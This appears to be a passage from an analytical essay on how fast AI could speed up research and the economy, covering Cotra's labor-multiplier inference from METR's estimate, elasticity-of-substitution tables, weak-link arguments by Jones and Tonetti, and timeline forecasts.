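Some papers settle the question by assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which better methods come from spending on computing, which rules out research that speeds itself up on fixed hardware. Whitfill also worked on two of the papers above that allow for this possibility. Until companies publish how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, a model's conclusion will depend heavily on which assumption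 its builders prefer.

### Cotra's inference from doubled progress

In November 2026, Cotra asked how much labor it would take to explain METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, rather than how much progress extra labor would produce. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra starts with the two sources of progress. A developer can train a model with more computing power, or find a *compute multiplier*, a method that gets more capability from the same computing power. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply a share *s* of progress, doubling the overall pace requires finding them 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. That is three times as fast if they supplied half, and two and a half times if they supplied two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

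Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that weights the two equally, so if computing power for experiments keeps growing as it did before, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor every month. For this reason she puts the present figure at perhaps 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

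She means that each researcher gets through ten days of work in a day, including the reading, thinking and typing, not that each has become a team of ten. She says Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people. Her distinction is the one between adding people and speeding up a chain of thought. It matters here because making researchers ten times as fast would avoid the duplicated work and extra meetings that come with ten times the staff.

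The squaring step carries most of the inference, and it depends on values that nobody has measured:

| Assumption about labor and experiments | Labor needed to find methods twice as fast | Labor needed to find them three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labor has two-thirds of the weight | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor has one-third of the weight | 8 times | 27 times |
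| Elasticity 2, equal weights | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| Elasticity 0.61, equal weights | 7.2 times | Impossible |
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | Impossible | Impossible |

The last two rows show that if AI labor made Anthropic find better methods three times as fast without extra computing for experiments, an elasticity of 0.61 with equal weights must be wrong. The most valuable part of the inference is that it turns a measurement of progress into evidence about the elasticity, but this works only if the measurement is right. METR got a lower figure of 1.4 by including other developers. At that figure, methods would have to arrive only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which requires about three times the labor under Cotra's own assumptions.

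Her figure agrees with the twelvefold speedup that staff reported, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since reasonable assumptions could have produced anything from 3 to 27.

The same arithmetic suggests how hard further acceleration would be. To make total progress four times as fast as before, Anthropic would have to find better methods 5.5 to 7 times as fast, which would take 30 to 49 times the original labor, before any allowance for harder discoveries. Millions of AI researchers could supply that labor, and under Cobb-Douglas it would be enough, but under a low elasticity they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) expects the bottleneck to shift in this way to hardware and verification. O'Shei's sensible test is whether faster research still produces new designs after it has used up the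 early improvements.

### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a broader case for slow change in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They compare production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. When tasks are complements, making one of them almost free adds little to output, because the others still take as long as before.

Software, for example, accounts for roughly 2 percent of the American economy. If AI made software unlimited and free, and the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else were 0.5, total output would rise by only about 2 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up growth, but output is only about 4 percent higher in 2040, and about 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

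The argument is strong as long as some necessary task stays slow. The tool view and the replacement view disagree about whether one will. Jones and Tonetti based their model on the history of automation, in which machines took over one task after another and people always kept many of the rest. If AI and robots could do every task, the chain would have no human link left, and a model fitted to that history would be a poor guide. But land, energy and the time concrete takes to set can also be weak links that hold up production.

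### Slow adoption and uneven headroom

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one side of the Asterisk discussion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed: inventing a method, building products on it, and deciding to use those products. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers, not just replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

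This claim is about AI's effects and would be compatible with enormous headroom, but they also doubt the headroom itself. They argue that human abilities come mostly from technology, not biology, so comparing AI with an unaided brain is misleading. They expect few real tasks in which human limits matter enough for AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess. For instance, they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections or other political events.

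Mathematics is now a second large exception, which counts against the general claim. The prediction about forecasting is better supported. Nobody has headroom in tic-tac-toe, because a careful child already plays it perfectly. The hydrologist's forecast also has a limit, because tomorrow's river level depends partly on rain that hasn't fallen yet, and no amount of intelligence can extract from her records what they don't contain. A better mind might ask for radar data or install another gauge, but it would then have to wait for the new information. Headroom is therefore likely to be large where the answer follows from facts already available, as in mathematics and much of programming, and smaller where the outcome depends on chance or missing data.

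### Forecasts of ability and of its effects

Published forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he had moved his estimate up to 2030 because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His two forecasts are consistent, because AI could surpass experts years before anyone has built the robots to do every job. Erdil is also the lead author of the economic model from which Tadepalli took the elasticity of 0.61.

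Simple extrapolation gives earlier dates. Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's figures, that research at the company will plausibly come close to full automation by the end of 2027. Such projections extrapolate from only months of data and assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Patel's change of mind has a similar weakness, since mathematics has proof checkers and most fields of expertise don't.

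Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI's abilities could improve quickly without much effect on the economy. AI might improve rapidly at "narrow" work that a program can check, including work on AI itself, while its "broad" abilities improved much more slowly. An explosion in narrow abilities would transform mathematics and software but leave most hospitals and building sites unchanged. It could also be brief, because some improvements have a fixed limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect engineer can only double its speed.

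Broad ability would not guarantee fast effects either. Chan and colleagues point out that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining special materials and getting regulatory approval all take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as a Cobb-Douglas function of thinking and of physical labor and equipment, and suggests using labor's share of the economy as the exponent on thinking. If that share is about 60 percent, 100 times as much thinking yields about 16 times as much research effort. The paper predicts very rapid change, but it also allows for a fixed delay of a few years before extra effort leads to new technology.

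Production functions don't capture every delay. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years takes at least five years. A better AI could choose more promising drugs so that fewer trials fail, much as the chemistry agent found its best conditions in half the measurements. It might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but researchers would need long trials to confirm that it does.

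AI's harmful effects may arrive sooner than its useful ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it one person at a time.
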